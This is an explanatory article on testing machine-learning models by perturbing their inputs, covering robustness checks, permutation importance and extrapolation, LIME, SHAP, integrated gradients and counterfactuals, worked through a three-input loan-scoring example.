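# Testing AI decisions by changing their inputs, and what fragile outputs say about reliability on new data

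## What changing an input can be used to find out

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's output depends on its inputs. An analyst changes one or more inputs, runs the system again and records how the output changes. Engineers and statisticians have used this method on mathematical models for decades. Researchers now also use it on machine-learning models, which are AI systems that learn their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a person. For example, a bank can raise the income on a refused loan application by 10% and see whether the model approves it, or a hospital can blur an X-ray slightly and see whether the diagnosis stays the same.

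People run such tests for different reasons. An applicant may want to know what the refusal depended on. An auditor may want to know how small a change would have reversed it. The bank may want to know whether a model trained on last year's customers will work in a new city. Because the same experiments can seem to answer all three questions, people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

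### A trained model as a function

A trained model is a function that takes in numbers and puts out numbers. The inputs may be the fields of a loan application or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, usually computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The decision is the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

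Two quantities describe how clear the decision was. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, and the confidence is the probability the model gives its top answer. Kalita and Singh (2026) define both this way in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. For example, an image classifier might give a photograph the logits 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "fox". The decision is then "cat", with a margin of 0.5 and a softmax confidence of 0.60. Because this confidence is calculated from the logits alone, checking whether the model is right on 60% of the pictures to which it gives such a confidence requires comparing its answers with the true labels.

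Now someone darkens the photograph a little, and the logits move to 1.7, 1.8 and −1.0. The darkening is a perturbation, a deliberate change to a model's input made to see how the output responds. The decision changes to "dog", with a confidence of 0.51. This change in the predicted class is called a flip. If the first two logits had moved only to 1.8 and 1.7, the answer would have stayed "cat", but the margin would have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, treats this kind of shrinking margin as a hidden instability, which a record of flips alone would not show.

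### From field trials to learned models

The method is older than computers. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it began in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for two variables whose relation is not a straight line. In the 1920s and 1930s, Ronald Fisher developed the design of experiments, methods for learning as much as possible from costly and noisy trials in fields and laboratories. Military planners applied related ideas to supplies and logistics during the Second World War. Factorial designs, in which the experimenter varies several factors in combination, spread in the 1950s. They can reveal an interaction, which is a joint effect of two or more inputs that does not show when each is changed alone.

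As computing became cheaper, researchers moved the experiments from the field into software. A simulation normally returns the same output each time it runs on the same inputs, so noise was no longer the main obstacle. By the 1980s, analysts could run a model on thousands of random input combinations. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a way to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations.

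*The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) lists practical uses of such analysis, including finding the inputs that hardly matter, so that a modeller can hold them constant or drop them, and finding the quantities on which better data would reduce uncertainty most. The engineering association IEEE gives an example from circuit design in its overview of the subject. Real resistors and capacitors differ slightly from their nominal values and drift with temperature and age. Sensitivity analysis identifies the components that contribute most to variation in the circuit's output, so the designer can spend money on better grades of those components.

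This procedure works whether or not a person wrote the model's equations. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, argue that methods for interpreting machine-learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, and that a separate community developed them largely without reference to earlier work in that field. One of their examples is a decomposition of functions that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Sobol' built his indices on it, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the approach under the name partial dependence.

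In an engineer's model of a river basin, one equation may describe how soil stores and releases water, and the links from input to output express hypotheses about causes. Razavi and colleagues point out that a neural network trained for the same task has no such part. If the engineer retrains it from a different starting point, a completely different group of neurons may perform the function of the soil equation. The relations in the network may also be correlations with no causal basis.

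Gaps in the training data cause another difficulty. Engineers can often reasonably run a simulation on any combination of inputs within its range. A model's training data, however, usually contain inputs that move together, as floor area and number of rooms do in house sales. If an analyst raises the number of rooms in a small flat to twelve without changing its floor area, the model still returns a price, but no sales in the data support it. Scholbeck and colleagues grant some force to the argument that such an output still accurately records what the model does, but they question what an explanation is worth if the model's behaviour there reflects nothing in the world.

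In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found one, hard to see with the eye, for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Researchers had expected a good classifier to ignore imperceptible changes, since these don't normally alter what a photograph shows. On one well-known image network, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. How the change was chosen mattered more than its size. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 found by the search reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The result showed that changing inputs can reveal a model's faults as well as help explain the model.

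### Three questions, and where the evidence for each comes from

**Which inputs drive the output?** For a long time researchers answered this with one ranking of inputs for a whole data set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) instead sought to explain why a model gave a particular case its label. One of their models separated the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal size mattered most for both relatives, but for opposite reasons, because one had smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other had larger ones. An analyst can use local methods to study a single case or global methods to study the whole range of inputs. Both kinds of method describe the model, so they can show that a higher income raises an applicant's score, but not that it makes people more likely to repay. Scholbeck and colleagues note that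 a predictive model alone cannot settle questions of cause in the world.

**How firmly does a decision hold?** To measure this, the analyst applies changes that leave the correct answer as it was and counts how often the decision stays the same. Kalita and Singh use six such changes on images: slight rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. If five of the six leave a prediction unchanged, its stability is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model whose predictions tend to flip under such changes is brittle. The calculation does not use the true label. Kalita and Singh distinguish consistency, which is the model's agreement with itself, from accuracy, which is its agreement with the true label. The two can differ by any amount. A program that approves every applicant is perfectly stable, but its accuracy is just the share of applicants who should have been approved.

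Changing inputs can show how a model's predictions shift without any labels, but measuring how its error rate shifts requires them. In *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis*, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2020) used about 32,000 records with 14 variables each, and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a stand-in for a bank loan decision. They shifted the make-up of the sample, for instance towards older people or longer working hours, and plotted two curves. One shows the share of people the model places in the high-income group, which they could draw from its predictions alone. The other shows the share of wrong predictions, which also required the recorded incomes.

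**How will the model perform on new data?** A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or population than the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday examples. A model that forecasts electricity demand from past use and weather fails once the climate changes or households adopt renewable energy. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats may be given a fox to classify.

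*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual names for kinds of data shift, which differ in what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability that each answer is correct for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

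An invented example shows why these distinctions matter for perturbation tests. A clinic's model predicts an infection for every patient with a fever and for nobody else. In the training data, half of the patients have a fever, and the infection is present in 90% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one. The model is therefore right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of patients. At a second clinic, only 20% of patients have a fever, and none of the clinic's patients have been tested for the infection yet.

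If the shift is a covariate shift, infection rates with and without fever are still 90% and 30%, so accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%. If it is a label shift, infected and uninfected people run fevers as often as before, 75% and 12.5% of the time, and fevers are rarer because only 12% of patients have the infection, down from 60%. Accuracy then rises to 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.88 × 0.875 = 86%. The model and the patient records are identical in both cases, so any perturbation test gives the same result. For example, switching the fever entry flips the prediction for every patient in both cases.

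*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and unlimited unlabelled new inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be determined only if some assumption about the shift fixes how the correct answers depend on the new inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for models that return several plausible labels at once, with a separate cut-off for admitting each class. Unlabelled inputs from the new setting do not in general reveal where the cut-offs should lie. Labelled inputs do, but halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many.

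Both proofs still allow prediction by methods that assume a particular kind of shift, and Garg and colleagues themselves offer a confidence-based estimator that did well on many real data sets. But the proofs show that such an estimate is only as good as its assumption about the world. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes existing estimators for taking all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions a shift may already have biased. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar distinction that scientists who build simulations have long made between verification and validation. They verify that the program solves its equations correctly, but however thoroughly they do this, they must also validate it by comparing its results with independent measurements.

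### A lender with three inputs

A model small enough to work through by hand helps in comparing methods. An imaginary lender scores each applicant by the formula

f = x1 + 2·x2·x3

where x1 is income, x2 is the length of the loan and x3 is job stability. Each input runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the average. The lender approves the loan when f is above 0 and refuses it otherwise.

Applicant A has an income well above average, a loan of average length and average job stability. The inputs are (0.5, 0, 0), and the score is 0.5 + 2 × 0 × 0 = 0.5. Applicant B has the same income but wants a much longer loan and has a slightly less stable job. The inputs are (0.5, 0.8, −0.2), and the score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.18. The lender approves both. An analyst can probe these decisions, but nothing in the example so far makes either of them correct or mistaken, because the formula contains no record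 of who repaid.

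## Choosing which changes to make to the input

The imaginary lender approved applicant B with a score of 0.18. If an analyst lowers B's job stability by 0.12, the score falls to 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 × (−0.32) = −0.01, and the lender refuses the loan. If the analyst lowers B's income by 0.12 instead, the score is 0.06 and the approval stands. Raising job stability by 0.12 lifts the score to 0.37. A report that B's approval is fragile or firm means little unless it includes which change the analyst tried.

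Before running the model again, the analyst has to decide what to change, in which direction and by how much, and whether the correct answer should stay the same.

### Tables, images and text

In a table, a single field is the natural thing to change because the result is easy to understand ("with 10% more income, the bank would have approved you"). The drawback is that fields seldom vary alone in real life. The direction of the change depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor who wants to know what would have reversed a refusal tries changes in the applicant's favour, while one who suspects that applicants overstate their income tries lower values.

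A single pixel is usually too small a unit to change in an image, since its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Analysts either cover a patch to find the region a decision depends on, or alter the whole image as a camera or software might. Kalita and Singh made their six changes to the whole image. They brightened images but never darkened them, so a model that fails in dim light could still look stable in their test.

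Text has no smallest step, and deleting one short word can reverse a sentence. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a test of language models from Meta, sort changes to a question into four groups:

- changes to words, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- padding, such as five quotation marks or blank lines at each end
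- paraphrases

Padding leaves every word of the question in place, so the correct answer almost certainly stays the same. Typos are closer to what users do, but they can destroy a word that matters. Paraphrases vary the wording most, and their quality depends on the writer, which in Brittlebench is the language model GPT-4o. The amount of change also matters. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of receiving a typo. Few people misspell half their words, so this setting is better read as a stress test than as a simulation of ordinary use.

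The purpose of the test determines whether the changes should preserve the correct answer. Analysts testing for brittleness need label-preserving perturbations, which keep the correct answer the same. To check that the model responds when it should, they need label-changing perturbations, such as removing "not" from a question. An analyst who only wants to know which inputs affect a score does not have to decide in advance whether the correct answer should change.

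The choice of change also depends on the task. Splitting words with extra spaces usually leaves a multiple-choice question answerable, but in a programming test the models copied the spaces into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was sound.

### Combinations that cannot occur

A common way to measure how much a model relies on an input is to shuffle that column of the table, so that each case receives another case's value, and record how much the error rises. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue against this practice in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. An earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), gives the example of a table that records both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The model's outputs for these men are extrapolations, meaning outputs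 for inputs unlike any in the training data, as is a pricing model's output for a small flat with twelve rooms.

To find out how much harm this does, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first five had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the rest had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. When the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three models. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other inputs of weight 1 for the forest and the network, and frequently above the input of weight 1.2. Shuffling still ranked the inputs correctly for the linear model, because the linear formula it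 had learned was also correct where there were no data.

A smaller experiment shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends on x1 alone, but x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, so the training cases lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling x2 scatters the test points over the whole square, including two nearly empty corners. Each decision tree in the forest cuts the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. The training cases in a box that reaches into an empty corner come from one end of the diagonal or the other. The forest's predictions in those corners therefore vary with x2, and shuffling makes x2 look important even though it has no effect on the outcome. The predictions of 100 neural networks trained on such data also differed more from one another the farther a point was from the diagonal.

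Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found a more drastic case in a well-known table of 506 records on Boston house prices. Their regression included products of pairs of inputs and predicted well on held-out data. Shuffling the residential zoning input raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so guessing the average price every time would have been more accurate than using the model with shuffled zoning values. When the researchers allowed only realistic changes, the error rose by just 0.72, and zoning no longer ranked as the most important input.

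The same model caused problems for SHAP, a widely used method that divides one prediction among the inputs. To explain a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP queried the model on artificial combinations of inputs, and the model predicted a price of −1000 for one of them. No type of model is safe from extrapolation in general. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest in this study, but in Hooker and Mentch's simulation it misled the forest and not the linear model. The products of inputs probably explain the difference, since they can grow very large once two inputs leave the range of combinations found in the data.

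Covering part of an image raises the same difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among inputs, warns that images with zeroed or blurred regions are typically very unlike anything in the training data. If the score for "dog" drops when a black square covers the animal's head, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar square.

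An analyst can test for extrapolation before trying to correct it. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the model's predictions on freely shuffled data beside its predictions on realistically changed data. A long tail of extreme values in the first plot reveals extrapolation. *TRIP* (2025) offers a formal statistical test of whether extrapolation has inflated the scores from shuffling.

### Keeping changes realistic, and what it costs

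**Conditional sampling** replaces an input only with values that plausibly occur alongside the case's other inputs. The simplest version groups similar cases and shuffles the input's values within each group. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a bell-curve scale, predict one input from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original units. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones if the Gaussian copula, a particular model of how inputs depend on each other, fits the data.

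The first drawback is this extra modelling. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers a fast sampler that accepts only numbers and assumes they follow a bell curve, and a slower one, built on random forests, that also accepts categories. Bins become less useful as the number of correlated inputs grows, because they must be wide to contain enough cases, and wide bins again allow unrealistic combinations.

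The second cost is that the score changes its meaning. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, work this out for a weighted sum of standardized inputs. If an input has weight β and a correlation of ρ with one other input, its conditional importance is

β²(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.19β², less than a fifth of its value for an independent input, even though the model uses the input in the same way. Some attribution methods that rely on conditional samples can also overstate an input's importance. When a model ignores x2, one version of SHAP still gives x2 an importance of ρ²β²/4, where β is the weight of x1. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about half the importance it gives x1.

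Researchers disagree about whether this shrinkage is a fault. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a conditional method for single cases, treats it as correct, because an input that nearly duplicates another adds little information. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a problem as extrapolation. Whether it is a fault depends on how the score is used. The shrunken score is the useful one for a bank deciding whether it can stop collecting a field, but it could badly mislead an auditor asking whether the model responds to that field.

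**Changing groups together** avoids much of the shrinkage. Take two standardized inputs, each with weight 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Conditional sampling gives each an importance of 0.19, while changing both at once gives 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Hooker and Mentch show that the joint figure cannot be recovered from any set of single-input scores they considered. They say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs and then retrain the model. However, a group score does not show which input in the group mattered, and testing every pair takes more computation, since 14 inputs already make 91 pairs. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a group may be correlated with the inputs outside it.

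**Generated neighbours** are the usual choice for images, where nobody can write down how one patch depends on the rest. To make them, a generative model fills a covered patch with plausible content. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls such methods the principled solution but notes that they add a second model, which also needs checking. If that model fills in a convincing wheel where one was covered, the classifier still outputs "car" and the wheel seems not to matter.

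Retraining the model without the input avoids strange combinations of inputs, but it requires a new training run for every input. It also shows what a new model could learn without that input, rather than what the existing model does.

Zhu and Apley prefer to move each case only to the edges of a narrow interval around its own value and add up the effects across intervals. This keeps every query near real data and takes little computation. But a score that Borgonovo and colleagues built on similar small steps ranked the inputs of the ten-input simulation wrongly and varied with the width of the intervals. Hooker and Mentch add that a purely local method can miss a sharp threshold between clusters of data.

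### The size of a change and its effect

Changes of equal size can't be treated as equally severe, as Kalita and Singh's audit of their six operations shows. They measured the size of each change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. They then counted how often four image networks changed their answers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

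| Change | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: flips | OCTMNIST: size | OCTMNIST: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images about half as much as brightening did, yet it flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. This may be because brightening alters all pixels in much the same way, while compression discards fine detail, and an image 32 pixels wide has little of that to lose. Noise changed the CIFAR-10 images least and still flipped more than twice as many predictions as brightening. The same amount of noise was far more disruptive on the retinal scans.

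The zeros for rotation on OCTMNIST arose because the operation left every image unchanged, so they are not evidence that the networks coped well with rotated scans. The scans are 28 pixels wide, so the outermost pixels lie 13.5 pixels from the centre lines, and a 2-degree turn shifts them by just under half a pixel. The software rounded each position to the nearest pixel, which undid the shift. On the slightly larger CIFAR-10 images, the shift at the border is just over half a pixel, so the rotation does change those images. Without the audit, a reader could have mistaken the zeros for perfect stability, and one in six of the tests behind every stability score on the scans would have been passed automatically.

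One kind of change is also a poor substitute for another. Kalita and Singh ranked combinations of model and data set by their average consistency, a score that combines stability with changes in confidence. On average, the ranking from a single operation had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with the ranking from all six, compared with 0.88 for five operations. When they made all six operations stronger on CIFAR-10, the consistency score became worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

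### Checking that the correct answer has survived

A flipped answer counts as a fault only if the correct answer stayed the same. Romanou and colleagues say that a change preserves meaning if the expected answer is unchanged and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They checked the riskiest changes most closely: typos, split words, merged words, and the deletion of small words such as "of". They had GPT-5 compare 2,400 changed questions with their originals, 100 for each kind of change in each of six benchmarks. GPT-5 judged that all but five (99.8%) kept the crucial information.

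All five failures came from two benchmarks and two kinds of change. These combinations account for at most 400 of the judged cases, so their failure rate was at least 1.25%, six times the overall rate. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could break the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make it unclear how two quantities were related.

Three human experts also judged 35 questions for each combination. They agreed with one another 89% of the time and with the judging model 94% of the time. This is good agreement, but it casts doubt on the figure of 99.8%. The model's answer is almost always "preserved", so in most of the 6% of cases where the experts disagreed with it, they must have seen a loss that the model did not report. By human standards, several per cent of the questions may therefore be damaged.

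Such checks have other weaknesses. The judges saw the original beside the changed version, which makes garbled words much easier to read than they would be in the changed version alone. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and graded them alongside human graders. A judge may overlook damage that doesn't affect its own reading, or favour its own style. A change can also make a question harder for both people and models to understand without altering the correct answer.

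Controls help to check the judges' accuracy. Unchanged items show how often a judge wrongly reports a change, and deliberately spoiled ones test whether it can detect real damage. Romanou and colleagues mixed bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, into the set that their human graders scored.

Kalita and Singh had an image-reading model classify 360 altered pictures, and 60 unaltered ones as controls, without seeing the labels. It gave the original class for all 420, but the check used only 20 pictures for each operation on each data set. An operation that changed the true class of one picture in ten would still go undetected in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). The check also left out the retinal scans, where noise flipped 21.9% of predictions. Until an eye specialist has looked at the noisy scans, nobody can be sure how many of those flips are faults.

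### Setting the range from real variation

For measured quantities, repeat measurements give a defensible range for the changes. Suppose a clinic takes every patient's blood pressure twice, and the differences between the two readings have a standard deviation of 7 units. Each reading then has an error with a standard deviation of about 7/√2, or 5 units. If the errors follow a bell curve, changes of up to 10 units either way cover about 95% of them. For text, a sample of real messages can serve the same purpose by showing how often users misspell words and what kinds of mistakes they make.

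A short checklist for planning the test:

1. Name the real source of each change, such as an instrument, a camera setting or a user's habit, and measure how much it varies.
2. Cover that range in both directions. Report anything stronger separately, as a stress test.
3. List the inputs that move together, and change them together or sample them conditionally.
4. Compare the inputs just before they enter the model, after any resizing or rounding, to confirm that each change has had an effect.
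5. Have people who know the subject check a sample for every kind of change and every data set, with unchanged and deliberately spoiled items mixed in.
6. Report flips separately for each kind of change, with its exact settings.

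## Finding the inputs that drive a single decision

Suppose applicant B, whose loan the imaginary lender approved with a score of 0.18, asks which of the three inputs mattered most. Some standard methods rank job stability first and others rank income first, even though the formula is one line long and each method's arithmetic is correct.

These methods all run the model on altered copies of the case. They usually track the model's score rather than its yes-or-no decision, because most small changes don't affect the decision and so reveal little. The methods differ in how much they change each input, how many inputs they change at once, and what they compare the case with.

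### Small changes around the case

The simplest procedure changes one input by a small step, leaves the others alone, runs the model again and divides the change in the output by the step. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods, gives the formula for this ratio, the elementary effect:

EE = [f(x with one input raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

With a step Δ of 0.1, raising B's income lifts the score from 0.18 to 0.28, an effect of 1 per unit. Raising loan length instead lowers the score to 0.14, an effect of −0.4 per unit, and raising job stability lifts it to 0.34, an effect of 1.6 per unit. Testing a model with d inputs this way takes d + 1 runs, so the lender's model takes four.

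The gradient is the list of values these ratios approach as the step shrinks towards zero. For the lender it is (1, 2·x3, 2·x2), which equals (1, −0.4, 1.6) at B. Software can compute a neural network's whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes as much computation as a few ordinary runs, however many inputs there are. This requires access to the network's internals, which the owner of a commercial model may not give.

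The gradient and the 0.1 steps agree here because the formula is a straight line in each input when the others are held fixed. They can disagree for other models. If the lender also deducted 0.3 from anyone with an income below 0.4, lowering B's income by 0.05 would have an effect of 1 per unit, while lowering it by 0.2 would have an effect of 2.5 per unit. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

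A large effect per unit also matters little if the input hardly varies. If applicants' incomes typically differ by 0.5 and their job stability by only 0.1, these differences move B's score by 0.5 and 0.16 respectively, so income looks more important.

### Replacing an input with a neutral value

Occlusion replaces one input at a time with a neutral value, called a baseline, and records how much the score changes. It also takes d + 1 runs. For the lender, the obvious baseline is the average, 0. Replacing B's income with 0 drops the score to −0.32, and the lender refuses the loan. Replacing either loan length or job stability raises the score to 0.5. The contributions are 0.5 for income and −0.32 for each of the others.

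B's approval thus depends on a good income, but a small change in job stability overturns it more easily than an equally small change in income. These findings are compatible because a decision can depend on one input even when the score is more sensitive to another.

The contributions sum to −0.14, although B's score is 0.18 above the average applicant's score of 0. The product of loan length and job stability lowers B's score by 0.32. Neutralizing either input removes that entire effect, so occlusion counts it twice.

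Photographs and sentences have no obvious neutral value. A blacked-out patch is unfamiliar to the model. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out. For text, the study replaces words with a mask token.

A common test compares explanation methods by deleting the inputs each method ranked highest and checking how far the model's score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that which method wins depends heavily on what the tester puts in place of the deleted inputs.

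### Fitting a line to nearby cases

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which changes all the inputs at once and then separates their effects statistically. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the case with random changes to the inputs.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, and report the weights as the explanation.

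If B's loan length changes by u and job stability by v, the product term in the lender's formula becomes −0.32 − 0.4u + 1.6v + 2uv. A straight-line fit captures the effects of u and v. Over many symmetrical changes, 2uv averages out, so the weights are close to the gradient, (1, −0.4, 1.6). In a small sample, 2uv acts as noise. With 100 equally weighted copies spread evenly up to 0.2 either side of B, the weight for loan length would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With 10,000 copies, this would fall to 0.003.

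Real models can be much harder to fit. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using census records with 12 inputs and 5,000 altered copies per person. At the median, the weights in an explanation accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the forest's outputs near the case.

The analyst must also decide how close counts as nearby. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) call this choice difficult in *Regional Explanations*, particularly with many inputs. They cite earlier theoretical work in which changing one setting made the weight of an important input vanish.

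### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to model predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method adds inputs to a baseline in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output when its turn comes. As Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, write it, the value of input i is

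φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the case's values and the rest take values from a background, which may be one baseline case or a sample of people.

With the average applicant as the background, adding B's income always raises the score by 0.5. Adding B's job stability changes nothing if loan length is still at 0, and lowers the score by 0.32 if B's loan length is already in place. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so job stability gets the average, −0.16. Loan length gets −0.16 by the same reasoning. The three values add up to 0.18, the gap between B's score and the average applicant's.

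An exact calculation needs every combination of present and absent inputs, which means 8 combinations for the lender's three inputs, 4,096 for 12 inputs and more than a million for 20. The model must also run each combination once for every member of the background sample. KernelSHAP, the version for models of any type, therefore tries only a sample of combinations and estimates the values by regression. Patel used 1,500 combinations and 40 background people, so each explanation required 60,000 model outputs and took about 2.5 seconds.

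Integrated gradients, also from 2017, divides the same gap in a cheaper way for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x and adds up the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For B and a baseline of zeros, this again gives (0.5, −0.16, −0.16). *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes how the result depends on the baseline, the path and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. With ten steps, and the gradient taken at the end of each step, loan length and job stability each get −0.176. The total is then 0.148 instead of 0.18, which shows that more steps are needed. The total can't be used to check the path in the same way, because a path that sets B's loan length first and job stability second gives job stability the entire −0.32 and still produces the correct total.

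Choosing a different baseline can reverse the ranking of the inputs. Suppose people who want a loan as long as B's typically have an income of 0.3 and job stability of 0.4. Such a person scores 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.94. Measured against this person, B's income contributes 0.2, loan length contributes nothing, and job stability contributes −0.96. Job stability is now the main driver of the result, whereas income was when B was compared with applicants in general.

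Amoukou and Brunel object that Shapley values credit inputs the model does not use in the case being explained. In a simplified version of their example, a lender scores homeowners on income alone and tenants on savings alone. Half of the applicants are tenants, the inputs are independent, and average income and savings are both 0. A homeowner whose income and savings are both 1 gets a score of 1. The Shapley values are 0.75 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0 for housing status. Yet no change in savings can affect this homeowner's score, while housing status decides which rule applies. The values correctly describe an average over switches between the two rules, but they would mislead a homeowner deciding whether to save more to raise their score.

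### The smallest change that flips the decision

Other methods look for the nearest input with a different decision. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, define a counterfactual explanation as a minimal input change that would alter the prediction. If the score behaves like a straight line near the case, the distance to a flip is about

score / length of the gradient

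For B the length is √(1² + 0.4² + 1.6²) = 1.93, so the estimate is 0.18 / 1.93, or about 0.093. A direct search on the formula gives a true distance of 0.092. At the nearest refusal, income is 0.046 lower, loan length is 0.025 higher and job stability is 0.075 lower.

If only one input can change, flipping the decision requires job stability to fall by 0.1125 or income to fall by 0.18. Changing the loan length cannot flip it, because the longest possible loan still leaves a score of 0.1.

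The estimate takes one run and one gradient, but it can be badly wrong for strongly curved models, and it fails for a random forest, whose gradient is usually zero. An analyst should always run the model on the proposed input to confirm that the decision flips. For models without useful gradients, a search may take hundreds or thousands of runs and still miss the nearest input that flips the decision. The distance also depends on the units, since a change of 0.1 in income counts the same as a change of 0.1 in job stability.

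### Matching the method to the question

| Method | Question it suits | Model runs for d inputs | Result for B (income, loan length, job stability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time change | What happens if this input moves by a stated amount? | d + 1 | 1, −0.4, 1.6 per unit |
| Gradient | Which tiny change moves the score most? | One run and one backward pass | 1, −0.4, 1.6 per unit |
| Occlusion | What if this input were ordinary? | d + 1 | 0.5, −0.32, −0.32 |
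| LIME | Which simple formula resembles the model nearby? | Often thousands | About 1, −0.4, 1.6 per unit |
| Shapley values | What accounts for the gap between this case and a comparison? | 2 to the power of d, or a sample | 0.5, −0.16, −0.16 |
| Smallest flip | What is the least that would reverse the decision? | One gradient, or a search | Changes of −0.046, 0.025, −0.075 |

A clinic worried about an imprecise blood-pressure reading should change one input at a time, by as much as the instrument's error. A bank explaining how an applicant differs from its other customers can use Shapley values, provided it names the comparison group. Someone who wants to reverse a refusal needs to know the smallest change that would do so, among the inputs a person can change.

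It is normal for these methods to disagree, because they are used to answer such different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

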